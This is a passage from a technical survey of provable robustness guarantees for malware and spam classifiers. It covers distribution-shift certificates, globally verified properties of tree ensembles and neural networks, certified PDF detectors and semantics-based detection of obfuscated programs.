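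The Lévy–Prokhorov distance handles both types of change. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow every input to move by up to ε and a share ρ of inputs to move anywhere at all. They apply it to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels containing the true one with a chosen probability, and work out exactly how far that probability can fall. For a malware detector, the same reasoning gives

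accuracy on D′ ≥ certified accuracy on D at radius ε − ρ.

This form of guarantee is probably the most useful for malware, because it uses existing certificates. Ignoring sampling error, RS-Del's certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes would guarantee 81% accuracy even if malware authors edited up to 128 bytes of every file and replaced a tenth of the files with any others. If only 1% of files grew by 2.1 MB, the guaranteed accuracy would be 90%.

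### Why the approach is hard to apply to malware

No published work appears to have computed a certificate of this type for a malware detector. The closest security application is in *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which uses a Wasserstein set to design detectors for attacks on computer-controlled physical systems.

The main difficulty is that the defender chooses ρ, the distance that the certificate covers, but malware authors largely determine how far the distribution actually moves. If it moves by 0.5, a certificate for ρ = 0.1 is still correct but doesn't apply.

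Past data can show that the total variation distance between old and new malware was large, because that distance is at least as large as any change in a detector's miss rate. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed 1.7% of malware from those years and, on average, 64% of malware from 2018 to 2025. The distance was therefore at least 0.62, and a detector with a certified accuracy of 91% on the old malware would have had a guarantee of at most 29% on the new.

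It is much harder to show that a distance is small, because the defender has to rule out a large change in the probability of any event. Weber and colleagues describe estimating such distances from data as largely an open problem, and Aolaritei and colleagues leave estimating ε and ρ to future work. Haque and colleagues measured how much the distributions of individual features changed between years, but small changes in each feature can accompany a large change in how the features combine.

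A defender has no sample of next month's files to measure. The defender could retrain often and assume that the next change will be no larger than past ones, which seems reasonable for ordinary drift, but an attacker can deliberately make a larger change. Research on drift has mostly not addressed this problem. *TIF* (2025), which trains Android detectors to cope with natural drift, leaves shifts chosen by an attacker to future work. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that existing defences against adversarial changes assume a fixed distribution, so robustness learned on older samples may not transfer to newer ones.

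A Wasserstein certificate also needs a distance between programs that reflects how much effort each edit takes the attacker. Neither Euclidean distance nor edit distance does this. With a distance that did, even a small budget would allow the attacker to pad every program in circulation, because padding takes little effort. The detector would therefore have to be almost unaffected by padding for the guarantee to be useful.

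A further problem arises when the proportion of malware changes. Sinha and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues treat files with different labels as infinitely far apart, so that an attacker can't simply relabel malware as benign. But if malware then grows from 1% to 2% of all files, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is infinite too. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) uses the term "domain shift" for changes in both the programs and the proportions of the labels. The defender can avoid the infinite distance by certifying malicious and benign files separately.

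None of these distances guarantees detection of a new family unlike anything in the old collection. Total variation and Lévy–Prokhorov bounds can include it in the share ρ, but only by counting all of it as missed. A Wasserstein bound includes the family's distance from known malware in an average. If the family makes up 10% of files and every member is at least 50,000 bytes away from any known program, it adds at least 5,000 bytes to that average, far more than RS-Del could tolerate.

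The approach may be better suited to limiting false alarms. The work on physical systems builds its Wasserstein set around ordinary disturbances, not the attacker's behaviour, and uses it to keep the false alarm rate below a limit. A malware detector could have a similar guarantee for new benign software. Developers of benign software have no reason to look for the detector's mistakes, so past changes in their software should be a better guide to future ones than they are for malware. In Haque and colleagues' experiment, the false alarm rate was 2.7% in the training years and 1.3% in 2018–2025, while the share of missed malware rose to 64%.

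## Properties proved for every possible input

A defender can avoid assumptions about the distribution of malware by proving a property that holds for every possible input. No detector that uses both labels can keep its label stable around every input, which would be the most natural property to prove, so researchers have looked for weaker properties that are still useful.

### Why some labels must be unstable

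In the toy example, the label had to flip somewhere between file A and file D. The same is true of any detector that assigns both labels, because single-byte edits can turn any file into any other. In a continuous feature space, the argument works for any distance, however small. It would fail only if no sequence of allowed changes could turn a malicious program into a benign one.

Limiting the attacker to insertions doesn't help. Adding a benign file to the end of a malicious one produces the same file as adding the malicious one to the front of the benign one. If insertions could never change a label, that file would have to be labeled both malicious and benign.

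One solution is to require only that a malicious label survive insertions. A benign label may change, so the detector can label the combined file malicious. Another is to guarantee the label only for inputs that the detector labels with high confidence, which leaves out those near the boundary. The defender can also limit how far the score may move and let the label change when the score is close to the threshold. A fourth option is to use GloRo Nets, which reject inputs near the boundary.

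### Five properties for security classifiers

The properties Chen and colleagues defined in 2021 use the first three of these ideas. Their classifier computes a score *F*(*x*) and labels the input malicious if the score is at least 0. A function *g* converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. With the usual choice, *g*(*F*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*F*)), a score of 0 means 50% confidence and a score of 3.9 means 98%.

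They call a feature low-cost if an attacker can set it to any value without much time, effort or money. In the table, *J* is a set of low-cost features, and *J*₁ to *J*_M are groups of them. Each guarantee must hold for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′ that meets the condition.

| Property | Condition on *x* and *x*′ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in feature *j* | *x*ⱼ ≤ *x*′ⱼ, and all other features are equal | *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*′) |
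| Stability in feature *j* | All features except *j* are equal | −*c* ≤ *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) ≤ *c* |
| High confidence | All features outside *J* are equal, and *g*(*F*(*x*)) ≥ δ | *F*(*x*′) ≥ 0 |
| Redundancy | All features outside *J*₁, …, *J*_M are equal, at least one of these groups is unchanged, and *g*(*F*(*x*)) ≥ δ | *F*(*x*′) ≥ 0 |
| Small neighbourhood | No feature differs by more than ε of its standard deviations | −*c*ε ≤ *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) ≤ *c*ε |

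For example, the toy detector from earlier labels a program malicious if 2*s* − *t* is at least 3, so in this notation *F* = 2*s* − *t* − 3. An attacker can easily add commercial-looking strings, so *t* is a low-cost feature. The detector is not stable in *t*, because each extra string lowers the score by one point.

Suppose the defender counts at most four strings, so that *F* = 2*s* − min(*t*, 4) − 3. Files A to E keep their labels, but changing *t* can now move the score by at most 4. A score of 4 corresponds to 98.2% confidence, so any program the detector labels malicious with at least that confidence will keep its label however many strings its author adds. File A scores 5 and can't fall below 3. File B scores only 1 and can still evade detection with two more strings, and the detector still misses file C.

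More generally, the high-confidence property holds if no change to the low-cost features can lower any score by more than *g*⁻¹(δ), the score that corresponds to confidence δ. An input with confidence at least δ has a score of at least *g*⁻¹(δ), so such a change can't lower its score below 0.

Redundancy is stricter than the high-confidence property because it requires an attacker to alter at least one feature in every group to overturn a confident malicious label. The small-neighbourhood property allows all the features to change at once, but only slightly. It measures each change in standard deviations because the features have very different scales.

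The defender has to decide which features an attacker can easily change and in which direction. For Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues based part of this decision on account prices in 6,125 advertisements from an underground forum. Accounts advertised with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those advertised with longer names cost $298. Prices also rose with the number of followers, so the researchers required that more followers never raise the spam score. A spammer who wants to lower the score through this feature therefore has to pay for more followers.

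### Logic ensembles and the verifier

The classifier is a logic ensemble, a list of rules of the form "if these conditions all hold, add *R* to the score". Each condition compares one feature with a threshold. Any set of decision trees can be written this way, with one rule for each leaf, but the rules of a logic ensemble may also overlap in ways that a tree's rules can't.

This structure makes it possible to check infinitely many inputs. Two inputs that fall on the same side of every threshold satisfy the same conditions and get the same score, so the verifier only has to consider the possible combinations of true and false conditions. It does this with an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints on whole-number variables:

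1. Give every condition a variable that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and give every rule a similar variable.
2. Add constraints that rule out impossible combinations. For instance, if a feature is below 2, it must also be below 5.
3. Make a second copy of all the variables for the changed input *x*′, and force the copies to agree on every feature that the property holds fixed.
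4. Add a constraint stating that the pair violates the property. For monotonicity, this is *F*(*x*) > *F*(*x*′).
5. Ask a solver for values that satisfy everything.

If the solver finds such values, they describe a counterexample, a pair of inputs for which the property fails. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every input, including those no one has collected or tested.

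### Training with counterexamples

Chen and colleagues build the classifier one tree at a time, repairing any violations before adding the next tree. They illustrate the repair with a small classifier for cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The classifier's two features are whether the page uses WebAssembly, a format for running fast code in a browser, and how many web workers, or parallel threads, it starts. One rule subtracts 1.99 from the score if the page uses no WebAssembly and has at most one worker.

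Adding workers to a page should never lower its suspicion score. But the verifier finds two pages that both use WebAssembly, where the page with one worker scores higher than the page with three. Someone running a miner could therefore lower its score by starting more threads, which they already have reason to do.

If the page with one worker gets its score from a rule that adds *R*₁, and the page with three gets it from a rule that adds *R*₂, the repair adds the constraint *R*₁ ≤ *R*₂ and retrains the classifier for one pass through the data. Ordinary training adjusts numbers gradually and can't handle abrupt thresholds, so the method temporarily replaces the thresholds with smooth curves. After each adjustment, it moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. If *R*₁ were 1.5 and *R*₂ were 0.9, both would become 1.2. The method then restores the thresholds and runs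 the verifier again. In this example, one repair is enough.

The constraint from each counterexample applies to every pair of pages that triggers the same two rules, so it removes many violations at once. The method also keeps all earlier constraints, but it may still need many rounds. In a second example, the share of a Twitter account's posts that contain links is allowed to change the score by at most 1. The verifier finds an account with 2,000 followers where this share changes the score by 1.31, and the classifier still violates the property after the first repair.

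If no weights satisfy all the constraints, training fails. Any classifier the method returns has all the required properties, because the verifier has checked the final version. The method can handle any property whose permitted scores form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two permitted combinations of scores is also permitted.

### What the properties cost

Chen and colleagues used datasets of 4,000 web pages (half of them cryptojacking) with 7 features, 40,000 Twitter accounts with 15 features, and 422,672 links posted on Twitter with 25 features. None of the three datasets contains executable programs. The table gives the share of malicious items detected, followed by the false alarm rate, both in per cent. The first row is for ordinary boosted decision trees (XGBoost).

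| Property enforced | Cryptojacking pages | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
| Monotonicity | 100 / 0.3 | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 |
| Stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| High confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
| Redundancy | – | 85.5 / 3.2 | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 100 / 0.3 | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 |
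| All of the above | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | – |

For spam accounts, enforcing all five properties had effects that seem modest, lowering the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and raising the false alarm rate by 0.1. But the high-confidence property more than tripled false alarms for spam links, and the combined properties raised them about tenfold for cryptojacking pages. Still, a classifier that simply left out the low-cost features detected only 79.9% of spam links, compared with 97.6% for the high-confidence classifier.

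Tighter limits reduce accuracy more. When Chen and colleagues lowered the stability limit for spam accounts from 8 to 4, detection fell from 86.0% to 83.5% and false alarms rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. Even a limit of 4 is fairly loose. A limit of 8 guarantees a malicious label only for accounts that score at least 8, which means 99.97% confidence. For spam links, the small-neighbourhood property allows the score to move by 15, so it protects only labels with at least 99.99997% confidence.

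A proven property can hold only because the case it covers never occurs. On the cryptojacking data, the stability property allowed a change in any one of the seven features to move the score by at most 0.1. Changing the features one at a time turns any page into any other, so no two scores can differ by more than 0.7. Some pages score below 0, so none can score above 0.7, which corresponds to 67% confidence. The classifier with all the properties therefore satisfies the high-confidence property at 98% only because no page reaches 98% confidence.

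The choice of features matters as much as the constants. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues put the low-cost features into four groups: the length of the name and profile, the number of tweets, the share of tweets with links, and the share with mentions of other users. Their redundancy property protects a confident label if the attacker changes features in only one group. The guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who posts a few hundred harmless tweets without links or mentions, which easily raises the number of tweets and usually lowers both shares, changing three groups at once. A malware detector would have similar problems, since adding a section to a program changes its size, byte statistics and several header fields together.

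The proofs provide a guarantee that ordinary robust training doesn't. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used adversarial training to make 13 neural networks satisfy one property each around the training examples. They then ran an attack that found violations in 11 of the networks, and the other two could still have violations that the attack missed. A network trained this way for all five properties at once detected 83.8% of spam accounts with 3.0% false alarms. The logic ensemble with proofs detected 81.6% with 2.4% false alarms, so the guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly.

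Classifiers trained to have these properties took a median of 25 minutes to train for cryptojacking pages, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with one minute for ordinary trees. The classifiers were small, with at most ten trees of depth 5. To keep the integer programs manageable, Chen and colleagues trained the first six trees of the high-confidence classifiers without any low-cost features, which gives those trees the property automatically.

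### Two copies of a neural network

Neural networks are harder to verify in this way. In the most common type, each unit outputs max(0, *u*), where *u* is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either on (outputting *u*) or off (outputting 0). A network with *n* such units has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Whereas local robustness concerns changes to one known input, a global property concerns two unknown inputs, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together, with up to 2²ⁿ combinations.

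Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as the gap between the winning class's score and the next highest score. For a given class and set of permitted changes, their tool VHAGaR computes the smallest gap δ such that no permitted change can alter the label of any input with a gap of at least δ.

In the original toy detector, two units of change can lower the score 2*s* − *t* by at most 4. Any program that scores 7 or more, including one that no one has seen, therefore stays at 3 or above and is still detected. The lowest safe score is 7, because a program that scores 6 can fall to 2 and evade detection.

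No solver can try every input for every δ, so VHAGaR turns the question round. It searches for the most confident input whose label a permitted change can alter:

maximize δ, subject to gap(*x*) ≥ δ and gap(*x*′) ≤ 0,

where *x*′ is a changed version of *x*, and a gap of 0 or less means that the original class no longer wins. At any time, the solver has a lower bound on the answer, from the most confident failure found so far, and an upper bound, above which it has ruled out failures. A user who stops the search early can still rely on the upper bound.

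VHAGaR speeds this up in two ways. It computes how units in the two copies must be related. For example, if a change can only darken a pixel, a unit with a positive weight on that pixel can't receive a larger input in the second copy. VHAGaR also runs an attack that starts from many inputs with a wide range of confidences and alters them to find confident ones that still fail, which quickly raises the lower bound.

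Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested their verifier, VHAGaR, on image classifiers with between 20 and 2,077 units. With a three-hour limit, the average distance between its two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier, Marabou. In one test, VHAGaR found within the time limit exactly how confidently a network could label an image as the digit 2 and still change its answer to 3 when someone blackened a small square in the middle.

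They also searched for failures only among the images in a dataset. On average, the most confident failure VHAGaR found had a gap about nine times as large as the largest gap found by the dataset search. A defender who chose a threshold from test files alone could therefore set it far too low. However, VHAGaR considers every possible image, including meaningless noise. For malware, the most confident failure could be a list of measurements that no working program has, and the threshold would then be higher than necessary.

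### Confidence in one input or in both

In June 2026, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues) presented a faster method for verifying a similar property. Here, confidence is the probability that the network gives to its chosen label, and τ is the required level. In the asymmetric version of the property, if the network labels *x* with confidence above τ, every input within ε of *x* must get the same label. The new, symmetric version is weaker because it requires two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label only if the network's confidence is above τ for both.

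Under the symmetric version, an attacker may be able to turn a program that the detector labels malicious with high confidence into one that it labels benign with low confidence. The defender therefore needs the asymmetric version unless the scanner rejects or double-checks low-confidence benign labels.

A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and a number of directions, along each of which a point may move by a limited amount. The method follows three of these through the network: one for the first input, one for the second and one for the difference between them. Suppose that an input can be anything from 0 to 1 and that ε is 0.1. The method writes the two inputs as

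*x* = 0.5 + 0.45*a* + 0.05*b* and *y* = 0.5 + 0.45*a* + 0.05*b*′,

where *a*, *b* and *b*′ each range from −1 to 1. Both inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, but they share the term with *a*, so the difference is 0.05(*b* − *b*′) and never exceeds 0.1. If the method treated the inputs as unrelated, it would have to allow a difference of 1. At the output, it checks whether any combination gives two different labels with the required confidence. If it can't decide, it splits the set in two and tries again.

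The table shows results for three networks with a time limit of two hours. One classifies particles for the CERN laboratory, one advises on avoiding aircraft collisions, and one recognises human activities from sensors. Input values are rescaled, and ε is the largest change to each value.

| Network | Inputs | Units | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | no result | 58 seconds |
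| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | no result | 115 minutes |
| Aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | no result | 11 seconds |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 seconds | 7 seconds |

Earlier work had proved this property only for networks of up to 15 units. For the activity network, an ε of 0.01 is half a per cent of each input's range. That is five times the largest change that Robinette and colleagues tried to certify for individual malware files, but the guarantee here covers only confident labels. At τ = 0.6 and the same ε, the tool found a real violation of the symmetric property, so the required confidence can't be much lower.

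Athavale and colleagues warn that these guarantees can be empty, like the cryptojacking one, if no input reaches the required confidence. They found at least one such input for every network except the aircraft one. That shows the guarantee isn't empty for those networks, but a defender would also want to know how many real inputs reach that confidence.

### Splitting on differences

A third group bounds the change in the network's output instead of requiring a stable label. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, consider properties of the form

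if no input value differs by more than ε, the chosen output differs by at most δ.

For a detector with a single score, this would protect the malicious label of any program that scores at least δ above the threshold.

An approximate analysis may give too wide a range for the difference in output. Branch and bound narrows the range by splitting the problem into cases and analysing each separately. Most verifiers split on whether a unit is on or off. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, splits instead on whether a unit's input is larger in the first copy of the network or in the second. In a tiny example, splitting on whether a unit is on or off gives a range of −0.15 to 0.15, while splitting on the difference gives −0.067 to 0.15. SABRE estimates which split will help most before making it.

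The tests covered 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 units, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. An approximate analysis without splitting solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved another 204, bringing the total to 39%. Splitting on differences didn't always work better than the usual kind of split, which solved 31 additional problems on one set of photographs, compared with 23 for SABRE.

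Fukuda and colleagues call the property global robustness, but their image tests cover only pairs of inputs inside a small box around one known image. Each pixel can differ from that image by at most 12/256 of the brightness scale. A proof of this type covers unseen pairs inside the box but guarantees nothing about unseen images outside it. The result for 9,518 units therefore cannot be compared directly with proofs that cover the whole input space.

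### How far this is from a malware detector

| Work | Largest model | Inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 10 trees, 25 features | all | median of 3 days, including training |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | 2,077 units | all images | limit of 3 hours |
| Athavale and colleagues | 500 units, 561 inputs | all within the normal range | seconds, where the proof succeeded |
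| Fukuda and colleagues | 9,518 units | a small box around one image | limit of 10 minutes |

A detector that uses the EMBER list reads 2,381 features, about four times as many inputs as the activity network, but it may not need many hidden units. Robinette and colleagues' accurate networks for this list had at most 16. A global proof for a network that small looks feasible with current tools, although its strength would depend on the confidence and the size of change it could cover. The activity network was also trained in a way that favoured small weights, which tends to make verification easier.

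Detectors that read raw bytes have much larger inputs. The version of MalConv in DRSM takes 2 MB, or about two million byte values, over 3,000 times as many input values as the activity network takes. None of these methods has proved a property for every possible input to a network with close to that many input values.

Even where a proof is feasible, small changes to every feature are a poor model of what malware authors do. The stability and high-confidence properties seem more suitable because they let the attacker set the chosen features to any value. They also cover combinations of features that no real program could have, which makes the proof harder than necessary but doesn't weaken it.

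### What survives drift

If a detector has a property proved for every input, it still has that property if malware changes completely next month, and nobody has to certify the new files one by one. In the toy detector that counts at most four strings, the defender can tell from a new program's score alone whether adding strings could hide it.

A benign label, like a certificate computed when a file arrives, also limits what the file could have been made from. If the detector has the high-confidence property, nobody could have made the file by changing only the low-cost features of a program that the detector confidently labels malicious.

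The proofs do not guarantee accuracy. A detector that gives every file the same score has all five properties but cannot tell malware from harmless files. Chen and colleagues split their datasets at random, so they measured detection rates on items from the same distribution as the training data.

The share of malware that the high-confidence property protects can also fall. For a distribution D′ of new malware, it is

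the probability that *g*(*F*(*x*)) ≥ δ, for a program *x* drawn from D′.

The share of malware that a proven high-confidence property protects can't exceed the detection rate, because a missed program has no malicious label to protect. The Android detector in Haque and colleagues' experiment missed 64% of malware from 2018 to 2025 on average. If that detector had had such a property, the property could have protected at most 36% of those programs, and fewer if the detector was unsure about some that it caught. No published work appears to have measured this share for a malware detector with such a proof. An attacker who tests programs in private before releasing them could reduce the share to zero.

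Another weak point is the list of low-cost features, which depends on what attackers can do cheaply at the time. If the price of Twitter followers collapsed, the proof would still be correct, but the classifier would still treat accounts with many followers as less suspicious, so spammers could cheaply buy a lower score. The defender would have to change the list and retrain the classifier.

Drift requires regular retraining, and every retrained detector needs a new proof. A training time of three days may be acceptable for a classifier that the defender updates every few months, but not for one that needs daily updates.

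## Guarantees over changes that preserve what a program does

A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that leaves its harmful behaviour intact. The ideal defence would be a detector that gives all programs with the same behaviour the same label. Writing *P* ~ *P*′ for two programs that behave alike, a detector *f* is semantically robust if

*f*(*P*) = *f*(*P*′) whenever *P* ~ *P*′.

The neighbourhood of a program is then every program that does the same thing, however different the bytes are. The earlier argument against stable labels around every input doesn't apply here, because it relied on a chain of permitted edits from a malicious file to a benign one. Edits that preserve behaviour can't turn a malicious file into a benign one, however many are made.

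### Why numerical distance is a poor substitute

A numerical neighbourhood includes lists of measurements, or feature vectors, that no working program has. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, tested this on PDF documents, which can carry malicious code that runs when someone opens them. They attacked several detectors by changing feature values freely, and on average the detectors caught only 0.62% of the altered vectors. When they turned the vectors into real PDFs, the attack failed in 94.25% of cases, because the changes had often broken the document's malicious function. Certifying only changes to meaningful features, as Robinette and colleagues tried, excludes some impossible vectors but still allows impossible combinations of values.

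The same neighbourhood also leaves out harmless edits, such as adding an unused 64 KB image to a program with a certified radius of 128 bytes. In the PDF detectors, inserting pages into a document can switch on up to 1,195 features, while changing its metadata affects at most four. A radius of four therefore covers metadata changes but not all page insertions, and increasing it to 1,195 to cover both also takes in any benign document within 1,195 features of the malicious one.

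### From edits to features

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what an attack on actual programs requires. Let *z* be a program, φ(*z*) its feature vector and *T*(*z*) the program after a sequence of edits *T*. A realistic attack has to meet four constraints:

| Constraint | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
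| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make every edit in *T* | Code can be added but not removed |
| Preserved semantics | *z* and *T*(*z*) give the same results on a suite of tests | Same output for the same input |
| Plausibility | *T*(*z*) looks genuine to a person | Code that seems hand-written |
| Robustness to preprocessing | *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*) for every clean-up step *A* | Removing dead code changes nothing |

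The second constraint relies on tests because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Some programs will pass every test and still behave differently on other inputs, so the tests admit too many programs. This error is safe for a defender, since a proof that covers the larger set also covers the programs that are truly equivalent. Relying on plausibility is riskier because it restricts the attacker only if a person looks at the file, and in automated scanning usually nobody does.

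An edit also tends to change features that the attacker didn't intend to change. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ, the result is

φ(*T*(*z*)) = φ(*z*) + δ + η,

where η stands for the side-effect features. Adding a function call, for example, may also require valid parameters and further imports.

In the toy example, six unused strings lowered file A's score from 8 to 2. Suppose the scanner now removes unused strings before it counts, so the attacker has to add code that uses them, and this code needs one more suspicious import. Six strings then lower the score only to 4, and the detector still catches the file. But two more strings lower it to 2, so here the side effect makes evasion slightly harder without preventing it.

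Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real program can exist only if an attack exists in the feature space, under the constraints that real programs place on features. A defender can therefore rule out evasion by checking feature vectors. If the detector labels as malware every vector in a set that includes φ(*T*(*z*)) for every permitted *T*, no permitted edit can evade detection. The set may include vectors that no real program could produce, but it must account for every feature that an edit changes as a side effect.

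The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change in the features exactly, which is rarely possible with software. Attackers usually have to search for changes that work, but the search can be quick. Pierazzi and colleagues added code from benign Android apps to malicious ones, using a collection of 170,000 apps. In a few minutes per app on average, they evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. Spreading the weights forces an attacker to change more features, but one added piece of code can change many at once.

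### PDF detectors that tolerate inserted pages

The PDF detectors show how a defender can base a proof on a more suitable measure of distance. A PDF is a tree of objects, with subtrees such as pages and metadata directly under the root. Chen, Wang and colleagues define the distance between two PDFs as the number of these subtrees that differ, so inserting a thousand pages counts as a distance of one. Their data had 42 possible subtrees.

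The detector is a neural network with 3,514 yes/no features, each recording whether a particular path occurs in the tree. An attacker who can insert anything under "pages" has up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ feature vectors to choose from. As in reachability analysis, the method covers them all at once by letting each feature that the insertion could switch on range from 0 to 1, and computes an upper bound on the loss.

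Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the worst loss after a permitted change:

*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + max over *x*′ in *D*ₖ(*x*) of *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*′)).

Here *D*ₖ(*x*) contains the PDFs that differ from *x* in at most *k* subtrees, and the upper bound replaces the maximum. Training therefore teaches the network to classify the files and makes its robustness easier to prove. After training, the same analysis checks each test file.

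The table shows the percentage of malicious test PDFs that the analysis could certify against four kinds of change. "Attack training" uses altered files without computing bounds, while the methods in the last three rows use them.

| Training | False alarms | One subtree deleted | One inserted | Two deleted | Any insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 |
| Attack training, one subtree | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 |
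| One deletion, one insertion | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 |
| Any insertions | 1.93 | 62.68 | 91.86 | 6.12 | 99.21 |
| All three | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.99 |

Protection against one deletion and one insertion raised the false alarm rate eightfold, to a level that may still be acceptable, while protection against any insertions raised it to almost 2%. The network with attack training has no certificates against insertion, but a direct attack restricted to one inserted subtree failed on 84.6% of files.

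In the fourth row, the analysis certified 99.21% of files against any insertions but only 91.86% against a single insertion. If the larger figure is correct, at least 99.21% of files must also withstand a single insertion, since that is a special case. The smaller figure is probably too low because of loose bounds.

These percentages are still based on 3,416 test files from the same collection as the training files. The permitted changes are far larger than 128 bytes, but each certificate covers changes to only one document.

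The researchers also ran attacks that ignored the limits. One altered real PDFs at random, kept the promising variants and checked that they were still malicious in a closed environment. For every file, it eventually evaded the network trained for one deletion and one insertion, but it needed to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. An attack adapted to the network with all three properties had evaded it on 56% of files after three weeks. Placing malicious content inside benign documents, which none of the properties cover, worked every time against the first robust network and about half the time against the second.

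### Undoing an obfuscation

An older line of research tries to remove the attacker's obfuscations before comparing programs. Obfuscations make a program harder to understand without changing what it does. In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2007) describe a program by its traces, the successive states it passes through as it runs, rather than by the instructions that produce them.

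One of their examples is a harmless program with two variables, *F* and *X*:

1. Set *F* to 1.
2. If *X* is 1, stop.
3. Subtract 1 from *X*.
4. Multiply *F* by *X* and go back to step 2.

An obfuscated version has two extra steps. After step 1 it replaces *F* with 2*F* − *F*, and after step 3 it multiplies *X* by 1. Neither changes anything, but a signature made of the four original steps in a row no longer matches. If *X* starts at 3, the values of (*F*, *X*) after each step are as follows, with the number of repeats:

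| Version | Values in order | With repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) twice, (1, 2) once, (2, 2) twice, (2, 1) three times | (1, 3), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) |
| Obfuscated | (1, 3) three times, (1, 2) twice, (2, 2) twice, (2, 1) four times | (1, 3), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) |

Once the detector removes the repeats, the two versions are identical. The same would be true with a thousand such steps, so the guarantee holds no matter how many there are.

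Removing repeats is not enough if the attacker adds 3 to *X* and then subtracts it again, because this creates new values. The detector can instead check whether the original sequence appears in order within the longer one, ignoring anything in between. Dalla Preda and colleagues call an obfuscation conservative if it preserves every original trace in this way. Inserting jumps, steps with no lasting effect or branches that never run is conservative, as is any combination of these changes. To handle renamed variables, the detector instead gives the variables in both programs standard names based on the order in which they first receive a value.

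If the attacker swaps two steps that don't depend on each other, the intermediate values change. A detector could allow for this by comparing only a few important states, such as the first and the last. But many harmless programs end with *F* = 2, so comparing fewer states is likely to cause more false alarms.

### Soundness and completeness

The guarantee needs a statement of which obfuscations it covers. Let *D*(*P*, *M*) = 1 mean that the detector reports program *P* as containing the known malware *M* or a variant of it. For a class of obfuscations *O*, Dalla Preda and colleagues use two definitions, here slightly simplified:

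- The detector is complete if *D*(*P*, *M*) = 1 whenever *P* contains *O*(*M*) for some *O* in the class. It then misses no variant of this kind.
- The detector is sound if *P* contains *O*(*M*) for some *O* in the class whenever *D*(*P*, *M*) = 1. It then raises no false alarms.

Suppose a detector drops certain details from programs' traces and compares what remains, written α(*P*) for a program *P*. If α(*O*(*P*)) = α(*P*) for every program *P*, the detector is complete for *O*. When a file contains *O*(*M*), that part of the file has the same remains as *M*, so the detector finds a match. The condition doesn't guarantee soundness, because an α that drops everything would satisfy it and match every file with every piece of malware.

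The extended version of the paper, from 2008, applies these definitions to existing detectors, including the semantics-aware detector that Christodorescu and colleagues published in 2005. That detector compares a program with a template of malicious behaviour, allows for different variable names, and checks that each value the template computes is unchanged when it reaches the step that uses it.

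| Obfuscation | Signature matching complete? | 2005 detector complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering code with jumps | no | yes |
| Inserting steps with no effect | no | yes |
| Renaming variables | no | yes |
| Substituting equivalent instructions | no | no |

Signature matching is sound for every obfuscation if the signature is ideal and occurs only in infected programs. The 2005 detector doesn't require the template's operations to be adjacent, but it fails on the last row because it still requires the same operations.

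The positive results assume perfect supporting tools. The 2005 detector needs one tool to recover the possible paths through a program and another to recognise code that has no effect on a given value. Real tools make mistakes, and even separating a compiled program's instructions correctly can be hard. If the detector misses some variants with perfect tools, it also misses some with real ones, but a proof that it misses none with perfect tools doesn't hold for real ones.

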